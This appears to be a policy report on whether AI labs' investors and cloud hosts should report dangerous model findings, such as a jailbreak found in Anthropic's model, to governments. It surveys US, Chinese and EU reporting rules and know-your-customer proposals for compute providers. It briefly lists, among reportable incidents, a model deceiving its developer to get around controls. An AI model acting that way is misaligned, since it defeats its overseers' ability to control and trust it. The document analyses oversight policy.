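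Mowshowitz counts new regulation and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation among the risks of government action. Another export order is easier to picture, because Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls when he lifted them in June. Anthropic also discusses the problems caused by the data retention rules for Fable, which Mowshowitz lists among the reasons for its slower growth over the summer, so a shareholder may see a safeguard as a cost.

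### The duties of a partner's own board

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are listed companies, and their directors have a separate duty to oversee serious risks. Delaware's courts set out the standard in a 1996 case about the health company Caremark. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings central risks to their attention, and they must not ignore its warnings. Microsoft is a Washington State corporation, but courts in other states often look to Delaware law for guidance.

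Shareholders rarely win suits over failures of board oversight, but some have got far enough to worry directors. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, for having no process to monitor food safety. A similar suit over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes settled for $237.5 million.

Amazon's directors would be more exposed to liability over Bedrock, where Amazon sells the model, than over the Anthropic shares. Judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for a bad investment, and in 2009 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's board had ignored the dangers of subprime mortgages. The duty gives a partner's directors a reason to make sure findings like the one about Fable reach them, but it does not require them to tell a government. Amazon has not said publicly whether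 Jassy told its board before he told Bessent.

### Trading on a safety finding

Now that Anthropic is listed, news of a serious jailbreak could move its share price, and someone who knows about it early could make money. Partners barely had this problem in June. US securities law forbids trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, so a partner that learns of a flaw under a confidentiality agreement must not trade the shares until the news is public.

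In 2016 the security company MedSec told Muddy Waters, an investment firm, about flaws it had found in St. Jude Medical's heart devices. Muddy Waters bet that St. Jude's shares would fall, then published the claims. US regulators later confirmed that the devices had weaknesses. An investor that found a jailbreak through independent testing of the public version of Fable might be able to do the same, although publishing the jailbreak before it was fixed could help attackers.

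These rules do not prevent a partner from warning officials, because a warning given for safety reasons is not a trade. But anyone who hears the warning may not be free to trade on it. In June, at least six companies contacted officials within about a day. If that happened now, each would have to consider whether its staff could still buy or sell Anthropic shares.

### Conditions on new money

An investor has the most influence before it pays. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy used that influence for safety in 2017, when it committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The money was a grant rather than an investment, so Open Philanthropy had no financial return to protect.

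Commercial investors have attached conditions to their funding for purposes other than safety. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure as a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI did restructure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments from it, including a safety committee that can halt its releases.

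Anthropic's investors had two recent chances to ask for something similar. One came when Anthropic sought their approval for the founders' voting control, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The other was the private share sale that accompanied the public offering. Google bought about $10 billion of stock and Broadcom about $1 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Neither buyer has announced a safety condition, and the known conditions on Google's other funding concern revenue.

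### Questions before the offering

Public officials pressed Anthropic harder than its partners did, at least in public. AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) reports that Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked Amodei in October to postpone the company's IPO until it had addressed safety and security concerns. Levine warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly damage the share price, according to JRJ's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). It made sense for him to describe the danger in financial terms, since he oversees pension funds with $330 billion in assets and has to look after the savings of more than 750,000 people.

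The New York City comptroller had a weak bargaining position. The city's stake in Anthropic was under $10 million, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, or about 0.003% of the pension assets. Anthropic opened talks with him, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reported no outcome as of 16 October.

On the day Levine's request made the news, Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get employee-level access to assess the company's risks. Amodei had proposed outside auditors in September, so Levine's letter probably didn't cause the decision. At the start of November, Levine repeated his warning and added that the offering weakened shareholders' rights, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026).

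Others made similar requests. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked the underwriter Morgan Stanley to postpone the offering, and on 10 November it urged prospective investors to be cautious. The day before trading began, Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) reported that officials from five Democratic-led states had asked Anthropic to explain how it reconciled its warnings of catastrophe with a stock-market listing.

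The offering went ahead anyway and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). With that much demand, Anthropic could easily do without a few cautious pension funds.

### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of a listed company can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. The result is usually advisory, but a large vote in favor can embarrass the board. Shareholders of Anthropic's three largest partners have voted several times on the risks of AI. The results below are rounded.

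| Meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2019 | Stop selling facial recognition to governments unless the board finds that it does not violate rights | 2% |
| Amazon, May 2019 | Commission an independent study of facial recognition's risks to rights | 28% |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on the risks of misinformation from AI | 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Set up a board committee on AI | 10% |
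| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on the risks of misinformation from AI | 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains data to train AI | 36% |

All six failed. Alphabet's result understates outside support because its founders hold about half of the votes. Excluding the founders' votes, the same number of votes in favor would have been more than a third of the total. Shareholders were generally more willing to ask for a report than to restrict a product, as the two Amazon votes in 2019 show. Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to police forces in June 2020, during nationwide protests over police violence, which explain the timing better than a vote a year earlier.

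None of the six proposals covered how the company would handle a dangerous finding about a lab it had invested in. Amazon's shareholders could, for example, ask in a proposal when the company's researchers must report such a finding to its board, the lab and the government. That proposal seems more likely to attract votes than a demand that Amazon stop selling Claude.

Shareholder proposals will be harder to use at Anthropic. Under the federal rules as they stood in 2025, a shareholder could submit one only after holding at least $25,000 of voting stock for a year, or a smaller amount for longer. People who bought in the offering would therefore have to wait until November 2027. Amazon and Google could not use their non-voting stock to qualify. Any proposal that reached a vote would fail if the founders opposed it.

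### Selling the shares

An investor that disapproves of a lab can sell its shares. No major investor in Anthropic is known to have done so over safety, and a sale would do little immediate harm to the company. As Zinner points out, once the shares are trading, the buyer pays the selling investor, so the sale does not change how much Anthropic has raised. A fall in the share price would hurt Anthropic later, when it wanted to sell more stock or pay employees in shares. A sale by Amazon would attract more attention, but investors might read it as a judgement about profits unless Amazon explained its reasons.

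### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The sharpest public criticism of Anthropic came from outside its shareholder base. On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

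According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the center made three charges. The first was that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, and Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports this. The second was that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The third, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, is more open to dispute, because a company may sincerely prefer a different law.

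The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, along with Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible. Such a mixed group can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading but disagree about what the company should do. Some signatories also had ties to xAI, a competitor. Igor Babuschkin co-founded it, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has advised it on safety.

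Anthropic answers part of this criticism in its prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other labs do not, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Amodei had publicly called for an industry-wide slowdown. A less careful lab might take the lead if Anthropic stopped alone, which explains why it does not. This is a weaker answer to the charge about branding, because a promise to slow down only if rivals do offers less than a promise to pause alone.

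The signatories did not ask shareholders to take any specific action, and the statement came too late to affect most decisions about the offering. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, about 7% above the offer price.

### Whether investors should have more influence

Some people argue that investors share responsibility for what a lab does because they fund it and expect to profit from it. This argument is stronger for those who bought shares directly from Anthropic than for someone who bought a few from another investor the next day. The direct buyers' money went to Anthropic, which estimated that it would keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale. Amazon and Google can hardly claim ignorance, since they host Anthropic's models and can test them.

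Others worry that investors with more power would use it to weaken safety commitments. SoftBank's terms for OpenAI support this view, as does the pressure on OpenAI's directors to take Altman back in 2023. Anthropic's founders sought extra votes partly to protect themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Investors who seem to care about safety are also not always trustworthy. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, seemed to care about AI safety and later went to prison for fraud. Amodei has said that he gave FTX only non-voting shares because he had seen warning signs about Bankman-Fried.

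The evidence so far better supports the second view, at least as a prediction of what commercial investors would do with more votes. But Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February, nine months before it had any public shareholders, so limiting outside investors' power is evidently not enough to preserve a safety promise. The founders' wealth is tied to the company, and they face the same competitors whoever owns the shares.

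Amazon and Google do not need votes to make narrower requests. Whenever Anthropic wants more money or chips, they could ask for a procedure for reporting dangerous findings, or for a retest after a serious jailbreak. Such requests carry little of the risk of giving investors control, because they would not let Amazon and Google dictate when Anthropic releases a model.

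## United States rules and bills for computing providers

No US federal or state rule in force appears to require a cloud provider or an investor to tell a government that another company's model is dangerous. If the law provided a procedure for such reports, Amazon and Google would have less need to ask Anthropic for one. Since 2021, though, officials and lawmakers have tried several times to require cloud providers to find out who is renting their computers and to report certain customers.

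### Who must report a dangerous model today

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its own models to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

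New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 impose obligations only on model developers. Google develops Gemini and hosts Claude, but SB 53 makes it responsible for reporting only on Gemini. An investor that doesn't develop models has no duty under either law.

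Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident even if Anthropic had made it. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

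This list excludes a jailbreak that nobody has used to hurt anyone. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the definition in the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, was broader in one respect because it did not require actual harm.

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and a cloud company could presumably use the same channel. The office can pass reports to the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a model off the market.

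The whistleblower rules in SB 53 are also narrow. They protect employees of a frontier developer whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from the developer's activities. An Amazon researcher worried about Claude would be protected only if Amazon itself qualified as a frontier developer, and perhaps only if selling Claude counted as one of its "activities". CSIS notes that RAISE has no whistleblower protection. New York's general labour law protects employees who report a serious danger to public health or safety, but it too concerns their own employer's practices.

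Federal reporting laws mostly require a company to report attacks on itself. Examples include the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, the Pentagon's rules for contractors, and the SEC's rule that listed companies disclose serious cyber incidents. Amazon might have to report a break-in if criminals used a jailbroken model to get into its own systems, but it would not have to report the jailbreak its researchers found in a test.

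Export law gives cloud providers some reason to ask what their customers are doing. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that a company may need a license to help train a model for a Chinese-headquartered customer if the company knows the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But a provider can comply by turning the customer away, without telling anyone.

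The Trump administration has added voluntary arrangements. Executives from six leading AI companies agreed in September 2026 to safety standards that President Trump called "morally binding" (AsiaOne, *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor might well ask a lab's cloud providers what the providers have found, but nothing published so far requires them to answer.

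### Attempts to make cloud providers check their customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities and watch for money laundering. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an order extending part of this approach to cloud computing. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, using them for attacks and abandoning them before investigators could catch up. The order told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records. Commerce would also be able to ban or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or accounts in particular countries.

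President Biden's executive order of October 2023 added AI. It created three separate reporting duties:

- Companies developing the largest models had to tell the government about their training runs and the results of their safety tests.
- Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where these were and how powerful they were.
- Commerce was to propose a rule under which cloud providers would report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

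Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the order's threshold was 10²⁶ training operations for most models and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second for computing clusters.

In January 2024 Commerce published a proposed rule that combined the two orders. It would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, to identify the customer's real owners, and to certify to Commerce every year that their checks worked. A provider that learned a foreign customer was training a covered model would have had 15 days to report it, with details such as the expected amount of computation, the dates and the type of chip. Providers would also have had to make foreign resellers follow the same rules, so that customers could not avoid the checks by buying through a middleman.

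The rule covered only foreign customers, so if Anthropic had rented the chips, Amazon would have reported nothing, and officials would have had to rely on what Anthropic told them under the 2023 order.

Commerce has not finalized the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which removed the instruction about AI training. His own 2021 order still directs Commerce to write rules on identity checks.

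California's SB 1047 would have gone further by covering American customers as well as foreign ones. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but it did not become law. When a customer rented enough capacity to train one of the large models the bill covered, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to find out who the customer was, what the capacity was for and whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator would have had to keep the records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run a model.

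Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller and more specialized ones might be equally dangerous. His veto message did not single out the section on clusters. But when Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduced SB 53 the next year, he left out the duties on computing providers.

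### The case for checking at the cloud provider

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the main academic case for these checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argued that computing power is practical to regulate because frontier training needs so much of it and only a few companies can supply it. They also saw a gap in US export controls on chips, since a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them through the cloud.

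Renting out chips also gives regulators more control than selling them. A government can't easily take back an exported chip, but a cloud provider can limit a customer's usage or cut the customer off at any time. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold set high, so that the checks would apply to very few cloud customers, and updated by officials together with the industry.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Egan and others, developed the idea by setting out four possible roles for providers. A provider can secure the systems it hosts, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers say about their activities, and enforce rules by restricting service. The paper also argued that providers largely have the information to tell whether a large job is training a model or running a finished one.

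The first three roles seem realistic, since a provider has to protect its machines and bill customers for using them anyway. Enforcement is harder to assign to a private company, because providers like Amazon and Google have mixed motives. Those motives would matter much less if a government made the decision and the provider only carried it out.

### A worked example: 25,000 chips for 116 days

Suppose a lab rents 25,000 chips from one provider, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The lab wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which SB 53 starts to apply.

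- Speed of the whole cluster: 25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁹ operations a second
- Time needed: 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The provider bills the lab for about 69 million chip-hours, but it doesn't automatically know how much of the chips' capacity the lab used, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. If each chip's theoretical maximum is 10¹⁵ operations a second, the lab is getting 40% of it. A provider that knew only the bill would have to assume 100%, which would give an upper limit of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

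That ceiling passes 10²⁶ on day 47, when the lab has actually performed 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A rule based on the ceiling would give officials more than two months' notice that a model above the threshold might be coming. It would also cause false alarms. A customer that got only 10% of the maximum from the same chips would receive the same bill but finish at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold. Providers could avoid many of these by using the measurements they take to keep the machines running.

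| Question | What the provider would learn |
|---|---|
| Who is training? | The account holder and the source of payment, and the real owner if the provider checks |
| How big is the run? | A ceiling from the bill, and a better estimate from measurements of the chips |
| Is it training at all? | Probably, from 25,000 chips working in step for months |
| Is it one model or many experiments? | Not with certainty |
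| What data is the lab using? | No, unless the lab agrees to show it |
| Can the model write cyberattacks or help make a weapon? | No |
| Do its safeguards work? | No, because the lab usually adds and tests many of them later |

The cluster thresholds can also miss a large training run. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 25,000 chips have a theoretical capacity of 2.5 × 10¹⁹, a quarter of the 10²⁰ that defined a large cluster in both Biden's order and SB 1047. The cluster section of SB 1047 would therefore not have applied to this provider, although the finished model would have exceeded the bill's 10²⁶ threshold. Chips have higher maximums in less precise number formats, so whether the cluster qualified could depend on which format a regulator counted. A threshold for the customer's total use over several months would have covered the run.

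Chip records would not have helped with Fable 5 either. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by typing requests into the finished model.

### Evasion and privacy

A customer could stay below the threshold by dividing the work among providers. In the example, the lab could train for 29 days with each of four providers in turn, moving the partly trained model each time. Each provider would calculate a ceiling of about 6.3 × 10²⁵ and have nothing to report. Officials could add up the four figures if every provider reported to the same office at a lower threshold, but they would then receive many more reports about harmless customers. Splitting work is not suspicious in itself. Anthropic, for example, uses several clouds for ordinary commercial reasons.

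A customer could also build its own data centre, rent from a foreign provider or use an intermediary to hide its identity. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it, according to Hashim and colleagues. Checks on a customer's real owner are meant to catch such arrangements, but they work only if the provider can trace ownership through any shell companies.

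Small jobs are an even harder problem. Someone with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can remove its safeguards with a little extra training. One hundred of the chips in the example perform about 2.4 × 10²² operations in a week, roughly 1/4,000 of the threshold. A provider can't investigate every customer of that size. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here, but a rule that misses small models can still be useful for large ones.

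The strength of privacy objections depends on what the provider has to collect. Identity checks on a few dozen companies renting tens of thousands of chips would intrude on very few people. Continuous monitoring would reveal more, including a lab's research schedule, to a provider that may compete with the lab. Foreign customers might also move to providers outside the United States, especially if they thought American officials would receive the records.

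US privacy law restricts what a cloud provider may voluntarily tell governments. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that store or process data for the public to give a government customers' communications, or records about customers, without legal process. A provider may disclose either if the customer consents or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. It is unsettled whether the act applies to prompts sent to an AI model, but a careful lawyer would probably assume that it does.

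Amazon's researchers had run their own tests, so the act would not have stopped Jassy from describing the results. But it could stop a host from telling officials about a customer's suspicious prompts, or even about an unusually large training run. Congress could remove this uncertainty by passing a reporting law. If the Commerce Department issued a regulation instead, a court might have to decide whether it overrides the act.

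### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft revived the idea of customer checks in *AI Safety Can’t Wait*, a policy paper published on 8 December 2026. Its president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass a bipartisan law in the first half of 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*.

The paper observes that computing providers, labs, platforms and companies using AI each see different risks and control different safeguards, so Microsoft wants customer checks at several points. These would apply to anyone obtaining "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk capabilities, such as a model with weaker filters. A provider would have to establish who the customer is and who ultimately controls the access. It would then keep watching for signs that someone had stolen the account, was evading the rules or was seriously misusing the service.

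This is broader than the rule Commerce proposed in 2024, which focused on foreign customers and on training. The second group of customers would include people who buy finished models on Foundry or Bedrock. Microsoft also wants other countries to adopt a common minimum, including shared triggers for closer checks, so that criminals can't pick the country with the weakest rules.

KBY Technologies reports that Microsoft modelled the checks on anti-money-laundering rules. Under the US version of those rules, a bank that suspects a customer sends the Treasury a suspicious activity report. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report and forbids it to warn the customer. That secrecy makes sense when the customer may be a criminal, but it would be harmful if the customer were a lab with a flawed model, because the lab needs the details to fix the model. Banks also file many reports to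 be safe. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. A government office receiving jailbreak reports at even a small fraction of that rate would struggle to find the serious ones.

Microsoft handles flaws separately from suspicious customers. It asks governments to distinguish three things:

- mandatory reporting of defined critical incidents
- cooperation to contain and repair them
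- protected sharing of vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signals

Amazon's finding would probably have belonged in the third group, since no attacker is confirmed to have used it. A host in Amazon's position would then have had a protected channel but not necessarily a duty to use it. KBY Technologies, citing TheNextWeb, says the paper proposes a deadline of 72 hours from confirmation for critical incidents.

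The paper's proposals would give the government much more power than current law does. Government testing would become compulsory before the release of the most advanced models. Smith also wants officials to have "explicit legal authority" to halt or delay a model they consider too dangerous. If other measures were not enough, officials could restrict a developer's access to resources such as computing power. Hosts would presumably have to enforce this, so a company like Microsoft could report a lab to the government and later have to switch off the lab's chips on the government's orders.

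In a speech in Washington on the same day, Smith compared his proposed agency to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. AsiaOne reports that he had also proposed licensing AI models in 2023, before Fable 5.

### What Microsoft stands to gain

Microsoft would find the customer checks easier to accept than many of its competitors. It says it already applies checks in proportion to risk on Foundry. A legal duty would force smaller cloud companies to build what Microsoft already has, and some might leave the market for AI computing instead. Microsoft proposes that large providers share their tools with smaller ones, and doing so would reduce Microsoft's advantage.

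Microsoft also has a commercial interest in open-weight models. Anyone can run them, so they create demand for computing power beyond a few big labs, as The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) points out. Smith presented customer checks as an extra layer of protection for these models. If Congress accepts that argument, it may be less likely to restrict the models, and Microsoft could keep renting out the chips they run on. The checks would not cover people who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

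Compulsory testing would slow down OpenAI, in which Microsoft owns a large stake, and could keep a new model off Azure for a while. But it would also slow down Anthropic and Google, and Microsoft's own models would not face the strictest tests while they stayed behind the frontier. It is hard to say whether Microsoft would make or lose money overall.

These interests are a reason to read the proposal's details carefully, particularly the thresholds and exemptions, but they don't show that the proposal is wrong. Egan and Heim had argued for customer checks three years earlier, and Microsoft is asking for powers that a future government could use against it.

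### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe duties for developers and evaluators in these bills, but mention no reporting duty for hosts or investors. Their summary may be too short to cover every minor clause, but a general duty on cloud companies to report other companies' models would have been a major one.

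| Proposal | Duty on hosts or investors | How the government would learn of a danger | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | None reported | Incident reports from developers, and independent evaluators | Block a dangerous model, but not set binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | None reported | Independent evaluators, before it decides on a licence | Refuse approval for a release |
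| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | None reported | Its own evaluators inside AI companies | Block a release, issue emergency orders, and limit the growth of capabilities |
| Microsoft's paper | Customer checks by hosts, and nothing specific for investors | Government tests, incident reports and protected sharing | Halt a release or restrict computing power |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill's requirements increased with the size of the developer. They included independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Supporters quoted by Capitol Releases said developers would also have to notify the government rapidly of an imminent threat. The July bill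 gave developers 72 hours to report incidents, and most of its definitions of a critical incident did not require that anyone had been harmed.

The bill would also have required large developers to join a federal register and disclose their beneficial owners, the people or companies that ultimately own them. Officials who received a warning about Anthropic from Amazon could then have looked up part of Amazon's financial interest in the matter. This provision would have required nothing of the investors themselves. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

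Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. Under the Act, Anthropic would have needed a licence to launch Fable 5, so the argument over the model would have happened earlier. However, Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak only after the launch, so a licensing system also needs a way for the regulator to receive new evidence and a rule on when the regulator can withdraw approval.

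The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with support from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

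Under the draft, CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve, or limit the "inputs" to their development, the most obvious of which is computing power. A cap on computing power could affect hosts even if the law didn't mention hosts, because a lab has no reason to rent more chips than it may use. Even then, Anthropic might still owe its hosts minimum payments.

### Where a host's report would fit

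Stricter duties for labs could reduce the need for hosts to go to officials themselves. If the July version of FRONTIER had been law in June and the jailbreak had met one of its definitions, Amazon could have told Anthropic instead of telephoning Washington. Anthropic would then have had 72 hours to report the finding to the government, and could have included its own analysis. But Anthropic would first have had to accept that the finding was serious enough to report, and in June it did not think so.

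A separate duty on hosts would deal with that problem. It could require a host to report a flaw above an agreed level of severity to CAISI and the lab on the same day, and to list which other models it had tested. The host would also need protection from lawsuits if it reported in good faith, since the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats probably does not cover jailbreaks. A company that must report what it finds may decide to look less hard, so the rules might also need to require a minimum amount of testing, at least for the strongest models a host sells.

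An investor that neither hosts nor tests a lab's models would have much less to report, and a legal duty on it would probably achieve little. The exception is an investor that learns of a danger through confidential meetings with the lab, as Microsoft might have done when it had an observer on OpenAI's board.

States may act before Congress does. California lawmakers introduced several AI bills when their new session opened in December, including some on independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. The federal Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft, would override state laws on model development for three years and could conflict with some of these bills.

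The Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto even a bipartisan bill, according to a Financial Times report that KBY Technologies cites secondhand. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it by Smith's deadline of mid-2027, those measures would begin around the end of 2028.

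## Reporting to the state in China and the European Union

US law lets a host decide whether to report another company's model. China and the European Union both require some reports, although neither wrote its rules for a case like Amazon's. In the best-known Chinese case, Alibaba Cloud, like Amazon, found a flaw in someone else's product. It told the developer first, and the Chinese government penalized it.

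### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

Log4j is a free software component, found in thousands of products, that records what a program does. In 2021, an attacker who got certain text into those records could make Log4j fetch and run code from the attacker's server. US government analysts rated this flaw, called Log4Shell, 10 out of 10 for severity, and Anthropic later used it to illustrate its severity scale.

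On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) says his email identified the faulty code and included a demonstration of the attack. Chen was following the ordinary practice of coordinated disclosure. Apache's volunteers began reviewing a fix on 29 November, but they worked in public, as open-source projects usually do. On 9 December Chen warned them that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, and Apache released a repaired version the next day.

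Alibaba told China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about the Log4j vulnerability on 13 December. A third party had already told the ministry on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information about cyber threats.

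Shen reports in *Apache Log4j bug* that Alibaba Cloud said its engineer had followed industry norms and that it had not at first realized how severe the flaw was. Someone at the company clearly knew that the attack worked, but the severity also depended on how many products contained Log4j. Alibaba Cloud promised to improve its compliance. Partnership in the platform was mainly a form of official recognition, but this was still useful to a company that was increasingly seeking government customers, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Concedes It Was Slow to Report Software Bug* (2021).

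### What the rules required and what the ministry faulted

China's rules on software vulnerabilities had taken effect on 1 September 2021, less than three months before Chen's email. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out what they require of different groups:

- Companies that provide hardware or software must verify a flaw in their own product immediately, repair it promptly and report it to the ministry within two days. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, they must tell that supplier too.
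- Network operators must verify and repair flaws in their own systems.
- People and organizations that look for flaws generally may not publish them before the maker has a fix. They also may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker.
- Others are encouraged, but not obliged, to tell the maker and the state's vulnerability databases.

Alibaba Cloud belonged to more than one of these groups. As the finder of a flaw in Apache's software, it was free to tell Apache and had no clear duty to tell the ministry. But it also had to report any of its own products that contained Log4j, and some very probably did because Log4j was so common. The Cyber Safety Review Board calculated that, for those products, the report on 13 December came 17 days late.

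The ministry said only that Alibaba Cloud had failed to "effectively support" its work on cyber threats, according to Silicon UK's *China Government Suspends Partnership With Alibaba Over Log4j*. It published no decision, and the Board could not establish the reason for the suspension. The rules punish a provider that fails to report with a warning or a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $8,000 to $80,000 at the time), so the suspension looks more like a response to poor cooperation than a penalty for breaking the rules. In July 2022 the ministry told the Board, through the Chinese embassy, that Alibaba's discovery and its report to Apache were "worthy of recognition". The embassy's representative would not answer follow-up questions.

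Some American accounts describe a broader duty than Duan and Xie or Shen find in the rules. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by a commission that advises Congress, says that companies and researchers must submit every flaw they discover. After what happened to Alibaba Cloud, a cautious Chinese company would probably do so whether or not the rules require it.

### What the state does with early reports

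The ministry must share the reports with the Ministry of Public Security and China's national cyber emergency team. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces who can then read them. The emergency team's partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and Topsec, a military contractor with reported links to the hacking of the US health insurer Anthem. Cary told The Record that it was as if US companies had to report flaws to the civilian cyber agency CISA, and the CIA and the National Security Agency then became partners in its database.

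It is harder to show that spies have used a particular report. Cary and Del Rosso cite three kinds of evidence:

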